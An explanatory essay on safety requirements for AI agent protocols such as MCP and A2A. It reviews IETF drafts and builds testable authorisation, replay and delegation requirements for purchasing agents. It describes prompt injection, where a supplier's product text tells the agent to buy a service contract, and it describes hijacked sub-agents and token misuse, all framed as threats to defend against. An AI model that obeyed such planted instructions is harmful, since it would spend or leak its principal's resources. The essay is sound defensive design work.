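# Safety Requirements for AI Agent Protocols: Authorisation, Consent, Provenance, Replay Protection and Tool Isolation

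## What agent protocols do and what a use case must state

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal on someone's behalf. It works largely through tools, which are external services or functions that fetch data or carry out an action, such as a product search or a payment. It may also hand part of the work to another agent. An agent protocol is a set of rules for what the messages in these exchanges contain and how the other side answers, so that one company's agent can use another company's tool or agent without custom code for each pairing.

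Engineers have proposed several such protocols, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent application to its tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. MCP is already widely used. When the project released a new version on 28 July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

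Many of these exchanges are between different organisations. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, gives the example of a restaurant booking. The diner's agent has to work with the booking service's agent, which needs the diner's credentials to reserve a table. If the reservation costs money, the diner will need to confirm the payment. The post also raises the question of whether standardising such confirmations would wear people out.

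Schott, Maisonneuve and colleagues (2026), four engineers from Deutsche Telekom, Nokia, Telefonica and Qualcomm, wrote *Taxonomy for Agentic AI Use Cases* for the IETF. They ask anyone who writes a use case for agent protocols to name its safety-relevant requirements. A use case here is a written description of a situation in which agents communicate, and a requirement is a testable statement of what a protocol, or a party using it, must do. They list four kinds of safety-relevant requirement: gates for authorisation and consent, provenance and citation, integrity and protection against replay, and isolation boundaries around tool calls.

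A purchasing agent touches all four. Suppose an office manager tells her firm's agent to buy twenty desk chairs for no more than €4,000.

### The loop inside an agent

Her request goes to the agent application, the ordinary software around the AI model. The application sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools, and the model writes a next step, such as a search of a supplier's catalogue. This has no effect on the outside world yet, because the model only produces text. The application turns that text into a message to the tool, waits for the reply, and adds it to what the model reads in the next round. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Schott, Maisonneuve and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same document, describes the cycle as plan, act, observe, refine and plan again. The cycle ends when the result meets some criterion, such as adequate coverage or a limit on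 cost.

The model retains nothing between rounds. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) points out that each call to a model processes only what the application supplies, so the application has to include the history in each call. The manager's instruction and the supplier's product descriptions therefore reach the model in one body of text, and nothing guarantees that the model will distinguish between them.

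That allows prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in data and wrongly treats it as an instruction. A dishonest supplier might write into a chair's description that purchasing agents must add a five-year service contract, and the model might comply. The agent would then be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a party tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In this case, the supplier has no authority to spend the firm's money but would get the agent to spend it.

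Schott and colleagues leave safety measures inside the model out of the IETF's scope because a message format cannot make a model interpret its input more reliably. They look to the protocol to limit what an agent can do, including an agent that has malfunctioned or that an attacker controls.

### One tool call, message by message

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is the program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent application that talks to it. The client usually begins by asking for the list of tools. The reply describes each tool and the inputs it accepts. It also includes how long the client may keep the list before asking again, which is five minutes in one sample from the specification. MCP's draft rules allow a server to show a caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

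Suppose the model now picks a tool for searching the catalogue. The client sends a message whose core looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_catalogue",
    "arguments": { "item": "desk chair", "quantity": 20 }
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC, a general convention for writing requests and replies as structured text. The full message also identifies the client application and lists the optional features it supports. The number 17 lets the client match the reply to the request. Under the Model Context Protocol, a sender may not give two requests the same number while both await an answer. Once the answer has arrived, the sender may reuse the number, so it cannot provide lasting protection against someone who resends an old message.

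Over the Internet, each request travels as a separate HTTP POST, the kind of web request a browser uses to submit a form. Since the July 2026 version, its headers must repeat the method and the name of the tool. A gateway, a checkpoint through which a firm routes its traffic, can then block a tool without reading the message body. A gateway that reads only those headers can block all orders, but it cannot tell an order for twenty chairs from one for two thousand, because the quantity is in the body.

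The server's reply contains the same number, 17, a marker that the call is complete, an error flag, and the content, which here is a list of chairs and prices. The application passes the content to the model, and the loop repeats.

Some calls cannot finish in one exchange. If the model next calls a tool that places orders, the server may require confirmation first, so it replies that it needs input and includes its question. The client obtains an answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. In a comment that the Model Context Protocol project published with the release, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gave two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data. Because the answer reaches the server through the client, a requirement that a person must approve an order has to address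 whether the client could invent or change the answer, as well as what the server asks.

The July version also removed sessions. Earlier versions had an opening handshake and a session identifier that linked later messages. Now each request is self-contained, and any copy of the server can handle it. A server that needs to remember something, such as a partly filled shopping basket, issues an identifier that the model includes in its next call. Requirements therefore cannot assume that a protocol session will supply proof of permission or a record of consent. The request has to contain that evidence or refer to it.

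### One delegated task, message by message

A2A lets agents delegate work to other agents. A tool has defined inputs and outputs and does no reasoning, whereas an agent plans for itself, may take hours, and may belong to a company that will not reveal how the agent works. Under A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills, the formats it accepts and its security conditions. Other agents can read the card, create a task, follow its status, receive partial results and cancel the task.

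If the catalogue has too few chairs, the purchasing agent turns to a sourcing agent run by another company. This makes the purchasing agent an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to others. Reddy and colleagues set out the messages for a long task of this type, and they find the same pattern in A2A. Applied to the chair order, the pattern is as follows.

1. The purchasing agent delegates the task: find twenty desk chairs, at most €4,000 in total. The sourcing agent acknowledges it.
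2. The sourcing agent works on its own and sends progress notices, for instance that two sellers have replied.
3. It finds a set for €3,900, but the seller wants a deposit that it will not refund. The sourcing agent pauses and asks for authorisation to pay.
4. The purchasing agent either passes the question up to the office manager or answers it under a policy that her firm has laid down.
5. The answer goes back down: yes, no, or yes with changed terms.
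6. The sourcing agent finishes and reports the result.

During the exchange, the sourcing agent may call its own tools over MCP or delegate again. The seller's order service then receives an order from an agent it may never have dealt with. That agent acts for another agent, which the service cannot see and which acts for a firm. The firm is the principal, the party on whose authority the agents act. The delegation chain is the sequence through which that authority passed, and the seller has to decide whether the chain is genuine.

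### Identity, permission and proof

That decision involves both authentication, which establishes who is at the other end of a connection, and authorisation, which determines what that party may do. A seller can be certain it is talking to the sourcing agent and still have no reason to think anyone agreed to a deposit.

Software usually shows its permission with an access token, a credential that lets its holder or a named user perform specified operations at a specified service. These operations are the token's scope. The firm might give the purchasing agent a token whose scope covers catalogue searches but not orders, instead of a password that gives full access. Many services accept a token from whoever presents it, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

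A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of a quotation changes its hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can in practice construct a different quotation with the same hash. The firm can therefore compare hashes to check that Friday's quotation is identical to Monday's. It cannot tell from the hash who wrote the quotation, because anyone can compute a hash.

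That requires a digital signature. The signer uses a private key that only they hold to compute a value from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. But the signature on an order stays valid however many times someone sends it. To avoid acting on a copy, the receiver also needs a way to recognise messages it has already seen, such as a nonce, which is a value used only once.

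### The draft by Schott and colleagues

The document by Schott and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF. A draft is valid for at most six months, its writers may change or replace it at any time, and under its standard cover text it should be cited only as work in progress. The Datatracker, the IETF's public register of documents, lists version 05, dated 4 July 2026, as an individual draft, which means that no working group had adopted it and the IETF had not endorsed it. This version expires on 5 January 2027, so anyone relying on its wording should check the register for a successor.

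A working copy of 23 January 2026 described a single use case and set no requirements for other writers. By 2 March, Schott and colleagues' version had three worked-out cases and a list of what every use case should contain. In the first case, deep search, agents research a question for minutes or hours across the web, company files and computing tools, check claims and keep track of citations. In the second, a small model on a phone or laptop does what it can locally, then strips or summarises sensitive data before passing harder work to a large model in the cloud. In the third, a group of agents finds and repairs faults in a telecom network with equipment from many vendors. A fourth heading briefly mentions procurement agents but gives no details.

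In the version of 26 June, Schott and colleagues replaced the use cases with a taxonomy and changed the title, and the July version updated the abstract to match. The taxonomy sorts the concerns of agent protocols into seven domains (transport; security and trust; discovery; identity; coordination and orchestration; data and context management; operations and management), which divide into 31 categories. The writer of a use case picks the categories that apply and notes for each whether an existing IETF protocol covers the need or leaves a gap. Schott and colleagues try this on another draft, about how agents and services find one another, and identify twelve categories, ten of them gaps. Such a profile is useful for deciding which engineers should work on what, but it does not by itself yield requirements, because an entry such as "authorisation: gap" shows where something is missing without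 specifying what to build.

The list of requirements for use cases remained after the change, and the sentence on safety is the same in July as in March. The sentence's meaning depends on the standards keywords, which IETF writers put in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks one that a party may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks a free choice. The same words in lower case have no special force. Use cases SHOULD state performance requirements where meaningful, and they MUST name the safety-relevant requirements that have implications for the protocol.

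The draft then gives the four kinds as examples without defining them, though the rest of it makes fairly clear what each is for. The table describes the harms in the chairs' terms and adds the taxonomy categories most relevant to each kind.

| Kind of requirement | Harm it prevents | Categories in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and consent gates | An agent pays a deposit, or takes some other step that nobody can undo, without permission from anyone entitled to give it. | Authorisation; safety; human-in-the-loop |
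| Provenance and citation | The manager relies on a price that nobody can trace to a source, or the firm cannot find out later which agent changed the order. | Provenance and citations; accountability |
| Integrity and replay protection | Someone along the route alters the order, or resends an old approval so that the firm pays twice. | Integrity |
| Isolation of tool calls | A faulty or hijacked catalogue search reaches the firm's payroll files or payment credentials. | Safety; agent-to-tool interaction |

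The term "protocol implications" limits what a use case must state. It includes a rule that the seller's service must refuse any order above the limit in the agent's token, but not a wish that the model distrust gushing product descriptions, since that would not change any message between the parties.

The sentence also covers more than the four kinds it names, because they follow an "e.g.". Elsewhere in the same draft, Schott and colleagues treat caps on an agent's rate of activity, which are not among the four, as a safety mechanism because they limit the damage from a malfunctioning agent. They say much the same about sending each party only the data it needs, which is also not on the list. A reviewer who passes a use case because it has an entry under each of the four headings may therefore have missed the requirement.

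This sentence has very little authority. It is a MUST in an individual draft, and nothing happens to a writer who ignores it. The engineers did not fully follow it themselves. None of the three March cases mentions replay, and the July version's security considerations section still contains only a note that someone has to write it. The IETF could not order changes to MCP and A2A either, since both belong to the Linux Foundation, and the chairs of an IETF (2026) meeting in July said that a new agent-protocol group could coordinate with that work but not direct it. The sentence is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a use case. Each of the four kinds corresponds to something that can go wrong with an order for chairs, and if a use case omits one, the protocol designer has to guess.

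### From use cases to numbered requirements

The draft by Reddy, Sarker and Yao, two engineers at Nokia and one at China Mobile, takes the step that the taxonomy leaves out. It builds on work by Schott and colleagues, among others, and like theirs, it is an individual draft. Reddy and colleagues first posted it on 22 May 2026. Version 02 followed on 26 August and expires on 27 February 2027.

Reddy and colleagues describe six situations. The first three are a single agent that calls tools for a user, an orchestrator with helpers, and a long task that pauses for authorisation, as the sourcing agent's did above. The other three are a network of agents that delegate onwards, a group of agents that reason together to reach a shared conclusion, and a mediator between agents and outside systems. From these they derive 45 requirements, of which ten apply everywhere and the rest belong to particular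 situations. Each has an identifier and one or more labels, such as "Transport" or "Security", so that an engineer can cite it, dispute it or trace it back to its situation. All are worded as "the protocol is required to" or something close to it, in lower case, without using MUST and SHOULD to mark different levels of obligation.

They cover the four kinds unevenly. They detail how authority passes from agent to agent and what a request for approval must contain. They also require encryption and integrity protection for all traffic in transit, and a verifiable record of how a request changed as it passed down the chain, although the draft places accountability and auditing in general out of scope. None of the 45 mentions replay, requires an agent to cite the sources of what it reports, or sets an isolation boundary around a tool call. The firm buying chairs could take much of its wording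 on authority and approval from this draft, but it would have to write its own requirements on those three points.

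## Mapping the parties and writing a testable requirement

The writer of a requirement first needs to know who sends what to whom and what could go wrong in each exchange. A heading such as "integrity" gives very little of this information. The steps are to list the parties, draw the path of every message, mark the trust boundaries, list the harmful outcomes, and then work out which messages must carry what information across each boundary to prevent those outcomes.

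Suppose a pump fails at a company's plant. Replacing it involves more parties than buying the desk chairs did. The maintenance manager tells the company's purchasing agent to find a replacement and allows it to spend up to €2,000. The purchasing agent has a research sub-agent search the market using another firm's search tool. The purchasing agent then asks suppliers' agents for prices, picks a quote of €1,840, and pays through a payment provider's tool.

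### Parties and message paths

The obvious list has six entries: the company (the principal, represented by the manager), the purchasing agent, the research sub-agent, the search tool, the supplier's agent and the payment provider's tool. But one entry may include several parties. *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* (Park and Siddique, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, distinguishes the running copy of an agent from the service it belongs to, the operator responsible for it, the party that delegated authority to it, and the component that holds its credential. It forbids protocols to assume that these are the same. The supplier, for example, may rent its agent from a software vendor, so a break-in at the vendor affects every quote the agent issues. Inside the company, the credential for the payment tool may be held in a gateway that the purchasing agent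 has to go through. So it helps to ask, for each entry, who runs it, on whose authority it acts and where its credentials are.

The messages then take these paths:

1. The manager sends the purchasing agent the task and the €2,000 limit.
2. The purchasing agent sends the research sub-agent a description of the pump.
3. The sub-agent sends queries to the search tool, which returns text from suppliers' websites.
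4. The sub-agent returns a shortlist of suppliers.
5. The purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price and receives the quote for €1,840.
6. The purchasing agent accepts the quote and sends the payment provider's tool a request to pay. The tool returns a receipt.
7. The payment provider notifies the supplier, whose agent arranges delivery.

Replies need as much attention as requests, since any text that hijacks the sub-agent will arrive in a reply. The payment provider's notice to the supplier is easy to forget because it never passes through the company's systems, but the supplier relies on it when deciding to ship a pump.

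### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parties that do not control one another. Schott and colleagues require every use case to identify its trust boundaries, such as the user's device, the edge of a company's network, and outside providers of tools and agents. They also recommend summarising each boundary's requirements for authentication, authorisation, confidentiality and audit records.

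They do not explain how to recognise a boundary, which can be unclear even to experienced engineers. The IETF's draft minutes of the July meeting on agent protocols, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), record Eliot Lear writing in the chat that he would like to understand what the trust boundary really is.

A workable rule is that there is a boundary between two parties unless one can change the other's software, read its logs and switch it off without asking anybody. The company can do none of this to the search tool, the supplier's agent or the payment tool, so there is a boundary between the company and each of them.

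The company runs both the purchasing agent and the research sub-agent, so by the test there is no boundary between them. It is still wise to mark one, because the sub-agent reads text from strangers, and an instruction planted in that text could put it under someone else's control while the company's servers appear normal. It is also wise to mark the link from the manager, because anyone who can send messages over it can spend the company's money.

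| Boundary | What crosses it | Worst outcome there |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and purchasing agent | The task and the €2,000 limit; questions and reports in return | An outsider poses as the manager and buys goods at the company's expense. |
| Purchasing agent and research sub-agent | A description of the pump; a shortlist in return | A hijacked sub-agent recommends a fraudulent supplier, or spends money with authority it never needed. |
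| Research sub-agent and search tool | Queries; text from third parties in return | Planted text takes over the sub-agent, which then leaks company data in its next queries. |
| Purchasing agent and supplier's agent | Specifications, delivery address and acceptance; a quote and terms in return | The company finds itself committed to a price or terms that nobody entitled to do so agreed to. |
| Purchasing agent and payment provider's tool | Payee, amount and proof of permission; a receipt in return | The money goes to a criminal's account, or goes out twice. |
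| Payment provider and supplier | Notice of payment | The supplier ships the pump because of a forged notice. |

The last row describes a harm to the supplier. A company that lists only its own losses will miss it, and the supplier's engineers may then refuse to connect to the company's agent.

### Who or what causes the harm

The same outcome can have different causes, and a defence against one cause may do nothing against another. Engineers therefore write a threat model, which describes what they assume an attacker can do. The IETF's standing advice, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003), uses the threat model to identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule out others.

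Rescorla and Korver's model of the Internet gives the attacker nearly complete control of the connection. The attacker can read, delete, change or forge any message, and the parties will not notice unless the protocol gives them a way to. This is close to what cryptographers call a Dolev–Yao attacker, after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who formalised the idea in the early 1980s. A Dolev–Yao attacker cannot break sound encryption or forge a signature without the key, but can repeat a message without doing either. Rescorla and Korver describe an attacker who records an encrypted credit card purchase and sends it again, so that the purchase goes through twice even though the attacker cannot read the message.

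Rescorla and Korver assume that the machines at the two ends have not been compromised. They consider protection against a compromised end extraordinarily difficult, though they note that a protocol can reduce the damage. Before agents became common, Arkko and Farrell (2020) argued in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* that this model was still valid but no longer enough, partly because so much traffic was now encrypted that attackers had moved to the ends. They wanted designers also to consider ends that are compromised, malicious, or have interests other than the user's. In *Possible 3552 changes*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Arkko proposed that design should start from the participants, their roles, and how much access to information and control over the others each should have. The 2020 draft expired, as did *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread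 [sic] model*, an IETF draft of additions to the guidelines.

The wider model is hard to avoid for agents, because the company chose its search tool and its supplier from a market, and either might be dishonest. A hostile search tool can return false prices even over a perfectly encrypted connection. Even if the supplier's agent isn't hostile, it may raise its €1,840 quote if it learns of the €2,000 limit, because it benefits from a higher price.

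Injected instructions are different because they make the company's own agent misbehave. An attacker who plants text on a supplier's website needs neither access to the network nor a stolen credential. If the text leads the purchasing agent to pay another account, the agent will make a correctly signed request with its own valid token. Park and Siddique therefore require that nobody treat a request's cryptographic validity as proof that it reflects what the principal currently wants, or that the credential holder is uncompromised.

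An honest agent can also make a mistake when there is no attacker, such as misreading a part number and buying a pump that does not fit. Signatures and tokens cannot catch this mistake, because every credential is valid, the price is under the limit, and the supplier delivers exactly what the agent ordered. Somebody might catch it by comparing the part number in the manager's request with the one in the quote, provided they receive both.

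### From a harm to a requirement

The worst outcome at the payment boundary is that money is sent to a criminal's account. The payment tool is the last party that could stop this, so the writer should ask what information the tool would need to reject the payment. It needs a record of the payee and amount the company authorised, in a form the purchasing agent cannot forge. A valid token from the agent is not enough, because a hijacked agent also has one.

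Something other than the purchasing agent therefore has to sign the authorisation, because if the agent holds the signing key, a planted instruction can make it sign anything. The company needs another component, here called the approval service, which is ordinary software that the agent can ask for an authorisation but cannot control. The approval service was not on the list of parties. Writing a requirement often reveals a party missing from the map, and the writer then adds it along with its boundary.

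A good requirement has six parts, and the table applies them to the pump payment.

| Part | What the writer has to settle | For the pump payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Which party has the duty? | The payment provider's tool |
| Condition | When does the duty apply? | Whenever it receives a request to pay |
| Duty | What must the party do? | Compare the request with what the company authorised |
| Message | Which message contains what the party needs? | The payment request, with a signed authorisation inside it |
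| Failure | What happens if the check fails or the party cannot complete it? | No payment, and an error reply |
| Test | How can someone else find out whether the party complies? | Send altered requests and inspect the provider's account records |

A use case might well contain the sentence "Payments must be secure." It has no party, no condition and no message in it, and two engineers could build incompatible systems that both satisfy it. With the template, one part of what its writer probably meant becomes:

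> **PAY-1.** On receiving a payment request, the payment provider's tool MUST verify that the request contains an authorisation signed by the company's approval service, that the authorisation is for this payment provider, and that the payee, amount, currency and quote number in the request equal those in the authorisation. If a check fails or the tool cannot complete it, the tool MUST NOT make the payment and MUST return an error that identifies the check.

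A tester begins with a correct request for €1,840, which should result in one payment. The tester then changes one detail at a time: the amount (to €1,841), the payee's account, the quote number, or the provider for which the authorisation is valid. In other tests, the tester leaves out the authorisation, signs it with the purchasing agent's own key, or makes the approval service's public key unavailable so that the tool cannot check the signature. Every one of these changes should produce an error and no payment. The tester has to check the provider's account records as well as the reply, because a faulty tool might send the money and then report an error.

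PAY-1 covers only part of what "secure" seemed to mean. A second copy of a correct request passes every check, so replay protection needs its own requirement. The approval service needs one too, because if it signs for whatever payee the agent proposes, a hijacked agent can obtain a valid authorisation for a criminal's account. Separate requirements also help with testing, since a failed test then points to one fault.

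Existing drafts are useful for checking a new requirement. Park and Siddique say that authorisation for a consequential operation MUST apply to a particular audience, operation and resource. The check that the authorisation is for this payment provider comes from that rule. Without this check, a thief could use a stolen authorisation at a second provider that also trusts the company's approval service.

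Some of their other requirements are harder to test. One is that a principal MUST be able to constrain an agent's spending by amount, currency, recipient, time and type of transaction. These are good fields to include, but the requirement doesn't oblige any party to refuse a payment that breaks the constraints. The company could set its €2,000 limit, every other party could ignore it, and the system would arguably still comply.

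Park and Siddique also address some requirements to protocol designers. For example, a protocol MUST define what happens when a sender retries a consequential task, and must offer a way to detect duplicates where a second execution would be unsafe. An engineer tests this requirement by reading the protocol's specification, but tests PAY-1 by sending messages to a running tool. Many needs call for both types of requirement. PAY-1 relies on payment requests having a field for a signed authorisation, so the protocol needs a matching requirement to provide that field and define its format. Otherwise, each payment provider will invent its own.

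### Stating what remains unprotected

A requirement should state its limits. The IETF requires every RFC, its term for a published document, to include a section on security considerations. Rescorla and Korver wrote guidelines for these sections because earlier ones had been weak. The guidelines require authors to state which attacks are out of scope and why, which the protocol is open to, and which it protects against. Authors must consider at least eavesdropping, replay, the insertion, deletion and modification of messages, and an attacker who sits between the parties and impersonates each to the other. They must also identify ways to overload the service, and they should describe the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains once the defences are in place.

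For PAY-1, such a statement might read as follows. The rule protects against a network attacker who changes the payee or the amount, and against a hijacked purchasing agent that tries to make a payment that differs from the one the approval service authorised. It does not protect against replay. Bribery of the company's staff is out of scope, because no message to the payment provider could reveal it. The residual risk is that someone steals the approval service's key or tricks the service into authorising the wrong payee.

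Rescorla and Korver reject the common shortcut of requiring an encrypted connection without stating what protection it is supposed to give. In the pump purchase, the supplier's quote reaches the purchasing agent over one encrypted connection, and the agent sends the details to the payment provider over another. In between, the agent can read and change them. Rescorla and Korver call protection of the connection "channel security" and protection of the message itself "object security". PAY-1 relies on object security, because the signature stays with the authorisation however many systems it passes through.

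They also require authors to consider use across the global Internet, across several organisations and without firewalls, even if only to justify excluding it. A company that plans to use its purchasing agent only on an internal network should still do this. Rescorla and Korver observe that protocols designed for closed networks often end up on the Internet, and that insiders are among the most serious threats anyway.

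### Protocol, endpoint or model

Only some of the needs that the map reveals belong in a protocol. Schott and colleagues require the writer of a use case to separate behaviour that a standard should cover from the internals of models, and gaps in standards from implementation choices. As a rule of thumb, if one party can meet a need alone with what it already knows, the need belongs in that party's own software (the endpoint). If a party has to check something that only a party across a trust boundary knows, the protocol has to carry that information. A need that only a better model could meet belongs in neither the endpoint nor the protocol.

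The company can enforce the €2,000 limit without a standard by having its own gateway stop any payment request above it. If the company also wants the payment provider to refuse a payment that the gateway missed, the provider has to receive something to check the payment against. Messages between the manager and the purchasing agent, by contrast, may need no common standard, because exchanges between a human and an agent are often very specific to that agent, according to an IETF blog post on agent communication.

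Even when a need belongs in a protocol, it seldom requires a new one. Park and Siddique want a new protocol only where existing ones cannot do the job. Slides from the July IETF meeting assign the work to existing groups, with authorisation going to the group that maintains OAuth (a widely used framework for access tokens) and agent identity to a group called WIMSE.

Engineers disagree about how much should go into protocols. The proposal at the July meeting, a common layer for sessions and shared context among agents, was broader than safety, but the objections to it also apply to safety requirements. According to the IETF minutes, Mark Nottingham asked why building this into the protocol would be better than managing it at the endpoints. Richard Barnes thought it looked like a problem for applications, and asked for an example of such a layer already working in a more stable setting. Stephen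 Farrell, co-author of the 2020 draft on untrustworthy endpoints, was concerned that the authorisation information agents would have to pass around was very complicated, and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely. He suggested waiting for a proof of concept. In a show of hands, participants favoured a working group but not the proposed scope.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, goes further and argues that protocols such as MCP and A2A are the wrong place for authorisation, because they only deliver messages, and that the decision has to come at the last moment before an action takes effect. Fatmi's system first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that requests that differ only in the order of their fields produce the same hash. It then applies the organisation's policy, taking account of current facts such as money already spent, and returns permit, defer (for instance,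 until a person approves) or deny. The component that carries out the action must refuse unless it receives a signed permit for that exact hash. If the decision service crashes or times out, the action does not go ahead. For the pump, a permit to pay €1,840 would not authorise a payment of €1,940, because the hash would differ.

This is a sound design for a company's own systems, and it is fast. Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 computer, where the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and reports that none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. That result is difficult to reconcile with the paper's figure for coverage, which Fatmi defines as the share of attempts that did not execute without a valid permit. Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9993 even when the tests included no deliberate bypass, which means about seven attempts in 10,000 did execute without a valid permit.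 Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately introduced, but the design should make those fail too.

The larger limitation is Fatmi's stated assumption that the components that carry out actions obey the decisions. In the tests, Fatmi controlled those components. In the pump purchase, the payment provider carries out the payment, and the company cannot install anything on the provider's servers. The provider can demand a signed permit only if both sides have agreed on the permit's format, what its hash covers and whose signature to accept. Fatmi allows protocols to transport decisions and permits, so the design depends on a shared message format once it spans two organisations.

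Ted Hardie argued at the July meeting that context has to travel among several parties and across trust boundaries, and that a protocol for this was complicated but tractable. Brian Trammell observed that companies already attach tracking identifiers to messages between their own services, and that this works in closed environments but not in open ones. Park and Siddique point out that a server today can validate an access token but may have no information about which agent is acting, who delegated the task, or whether the purchase is within a spending limit. More checking at the server would not help, because another organisation holds the missing facts.

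The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The party that causes the effect should make the check, as Fatmi wants, and the message should carry whatever that party cannot find out for itself. Farrell's doubt is still serious, though. PAY-1 involves one company, one signature and one provider, so it does not show that the same approach will work when authority passes through four agents in four companies. That uncertainty is a reason to keep the shared part small. Trammell asked for the minimum set of building blocks that would make the new interactions work, and Justin Richer noted that not every part of a system should know everything.

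Every additional field also discloses information. In the pump purchase, the payment provider needs the authorised amount of €1,840 but not the €2,000 limit. The supplier's agent should receive neither the limit nor any message from which it could infer the limit.

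## Specifying authority that passes from agent to agent

PAY-1 covers a payment that the company's own agent requests, but often another agent makes the request on its behalf. Suppose the company has outsourced its payments to an accounting firm. The company's purchasing agent chooses the quote of €1,840 and asks the firm's settlement agent to pay it. The settlement agent then calls the payment provider's tool, which never exchanges a message with the purchasing agent.

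Anyone writing a use case with a chain like this has to answer six questions about authority. The table gives the answers for the pump and shows where each one can go.

| Question | Answer for the pump payment | Where the answer can go |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority is it? | The company's | The token's subject, with the acting agent in a separate field |
| For which operations? | One payment of €1,840 to the supplier, for quote Q-2291 | The token's scope, or a more detailed description |
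| At which service? | The payment provider's tool | The token's audience |
| For how long? | Until 14:10 today | The token's expiry time |
| May the holder pass it on? | The purchasing agent may; the settlement agent may not | A list of permitted next holders, or a rule at the issuer |
| How does the company withdraw it? | It notifies its approval service, and the provider refuses payment within 60 seconds | Outside the token |

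If the use case leaves a row blank, the system's developers will fill it in, usually with the most permissive answer. For example, an ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so any holder can pass it on.

### How an agent obtains a token under MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the official rules for the July 2026 version. They build on OAuth, the framework for access tokens, but make authorisation optional. Merely naming MCP in a use case therefore leaves all six questions unanswered.

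OAuth separates the service that accepts tokens from the authorisation server, which issues them. The two may belong to different organisations, so the company's approval service can act as the authorisation server if the payment provider agrees to trust it. A provider with thousands of customers might insist on running its own. In the simplest case, where the purchasing agent calls the payment tool itself, the flow is as follows.

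1. The agent application calls the payment tool without a token. The tool refuses with the status code 401 and gives the address of a document about itself.
2. The application reads the document, which lists the authorisation servers that the tool trusts. It then reads the chosen server's own description to learn where to send the next requests. The agent doesn't have to guess where to ask for permission.
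3. The application identifies itself. The preferred identifier is a web address where the authorisation server can read a description of the application, so the two need no earlier relationship.
4. The application generates a random secret and opens the manager's browser at the authorisation server. The request contains a hash of the secret, the scope the agent wants and the address of the payment tool.
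5. The manager signs in and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code and, usually, the server's own identifier.
6. The application compares this identifier with the one it recorded earlier and rejects the response if they differ. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which a dishonest authorisation server tricks an application into handing over a code that an honest server issued.
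7. The application exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code cannot do this, because the hash does not reveal the secret.
8. The application repeats its call with the token attached, and attaches it to every later call.

Authorisation servers should send their identifier for the check in step 6, but they do not have to. If a server neither sends it nor advertises that it does, the application proceeds without the check. The Model Context Protocol project expects a later version of the protocol to make the identifier compulsory, but use cases that involve several authorisation servers should require it now.

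The address in step 4 comes from RFC 8707, which lets a client state where it intends to use a token. The authorisation server can then restrict the token to that audience, and under MCP the tool must reject any token issued for another service. Without the restriction, if the search tool and the payment tool both trust the approval service, a malicious search tool could take the token it receives with a query and present it to the payment tool. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls this kind of audience confusion the most common exploit in production.

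MCP servers must not forward a client's token either. If the payment tool has to call a bank, it must obtain its own token for the bank. This keeps the company's token from spreading, but it creates a problem for chains, because the bank receives a token in the payment provider's name that doesn't identify the company.

### From a broad scope to a single payment

A scope is usually a short label such as `payments:create`. It lets the tool distinguish a payment from a search, but it cannot specify the amount or the payee, so a token with this scope would authorise a payment of either €1,840 or €184,000.

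Scopes also tend to grow. When a token does not cover a request, the MCP server should refuse it and name the scope the request needs. The client then asks for a new token that combines this scope with everything it requested before, so that it does not lose permissions it still needs. A purchasing agent that starts with catalogue searches and later needs to pay will therefore hold both permissions from then on. A use case can avoid this by requiring a separate token for payments.

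RFC 9396 replaces the label with a structured description. The client sends a list of objects, each with a type and whatever fields that type defines, and the authorisation server can put the approved version in the token. PAY-1 already lists the fields for the pump: payee, amount, currency and quote number. A hijacked agent with this token can still make the payment the company approved, but the tool will reject any other payment.

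The approval service and the payment provider must agree on what each field means, for instance whether an amount of €1,840 includes tax and bank fees. MCP's authorisation page does not list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, so this level of detail has to be specified explicitly for any use case that needs it.

### Naming the company and the agent in one token

When the settlement agent joins the chain, the provider needs to know who is acting and on whose authority. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, can supply both. The settlement agent sends the authorisation server the token it received from the purchasing agent, together with proof of its own identity. The authorisation server returns a new token, whose contents might be:

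```json
{
  "iss": "https://approvals.company.example",
  "aud": "https://pay.provider.example",
  "sub": "company-4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "settlement-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  },
  "exp": 1796739000,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice_payment",
    "payee": "supplier-account-88",
    "amount": "1840.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "quote": "Q-2291"
  }],
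  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash-of-settlement-agent's-public-key" }
}
```

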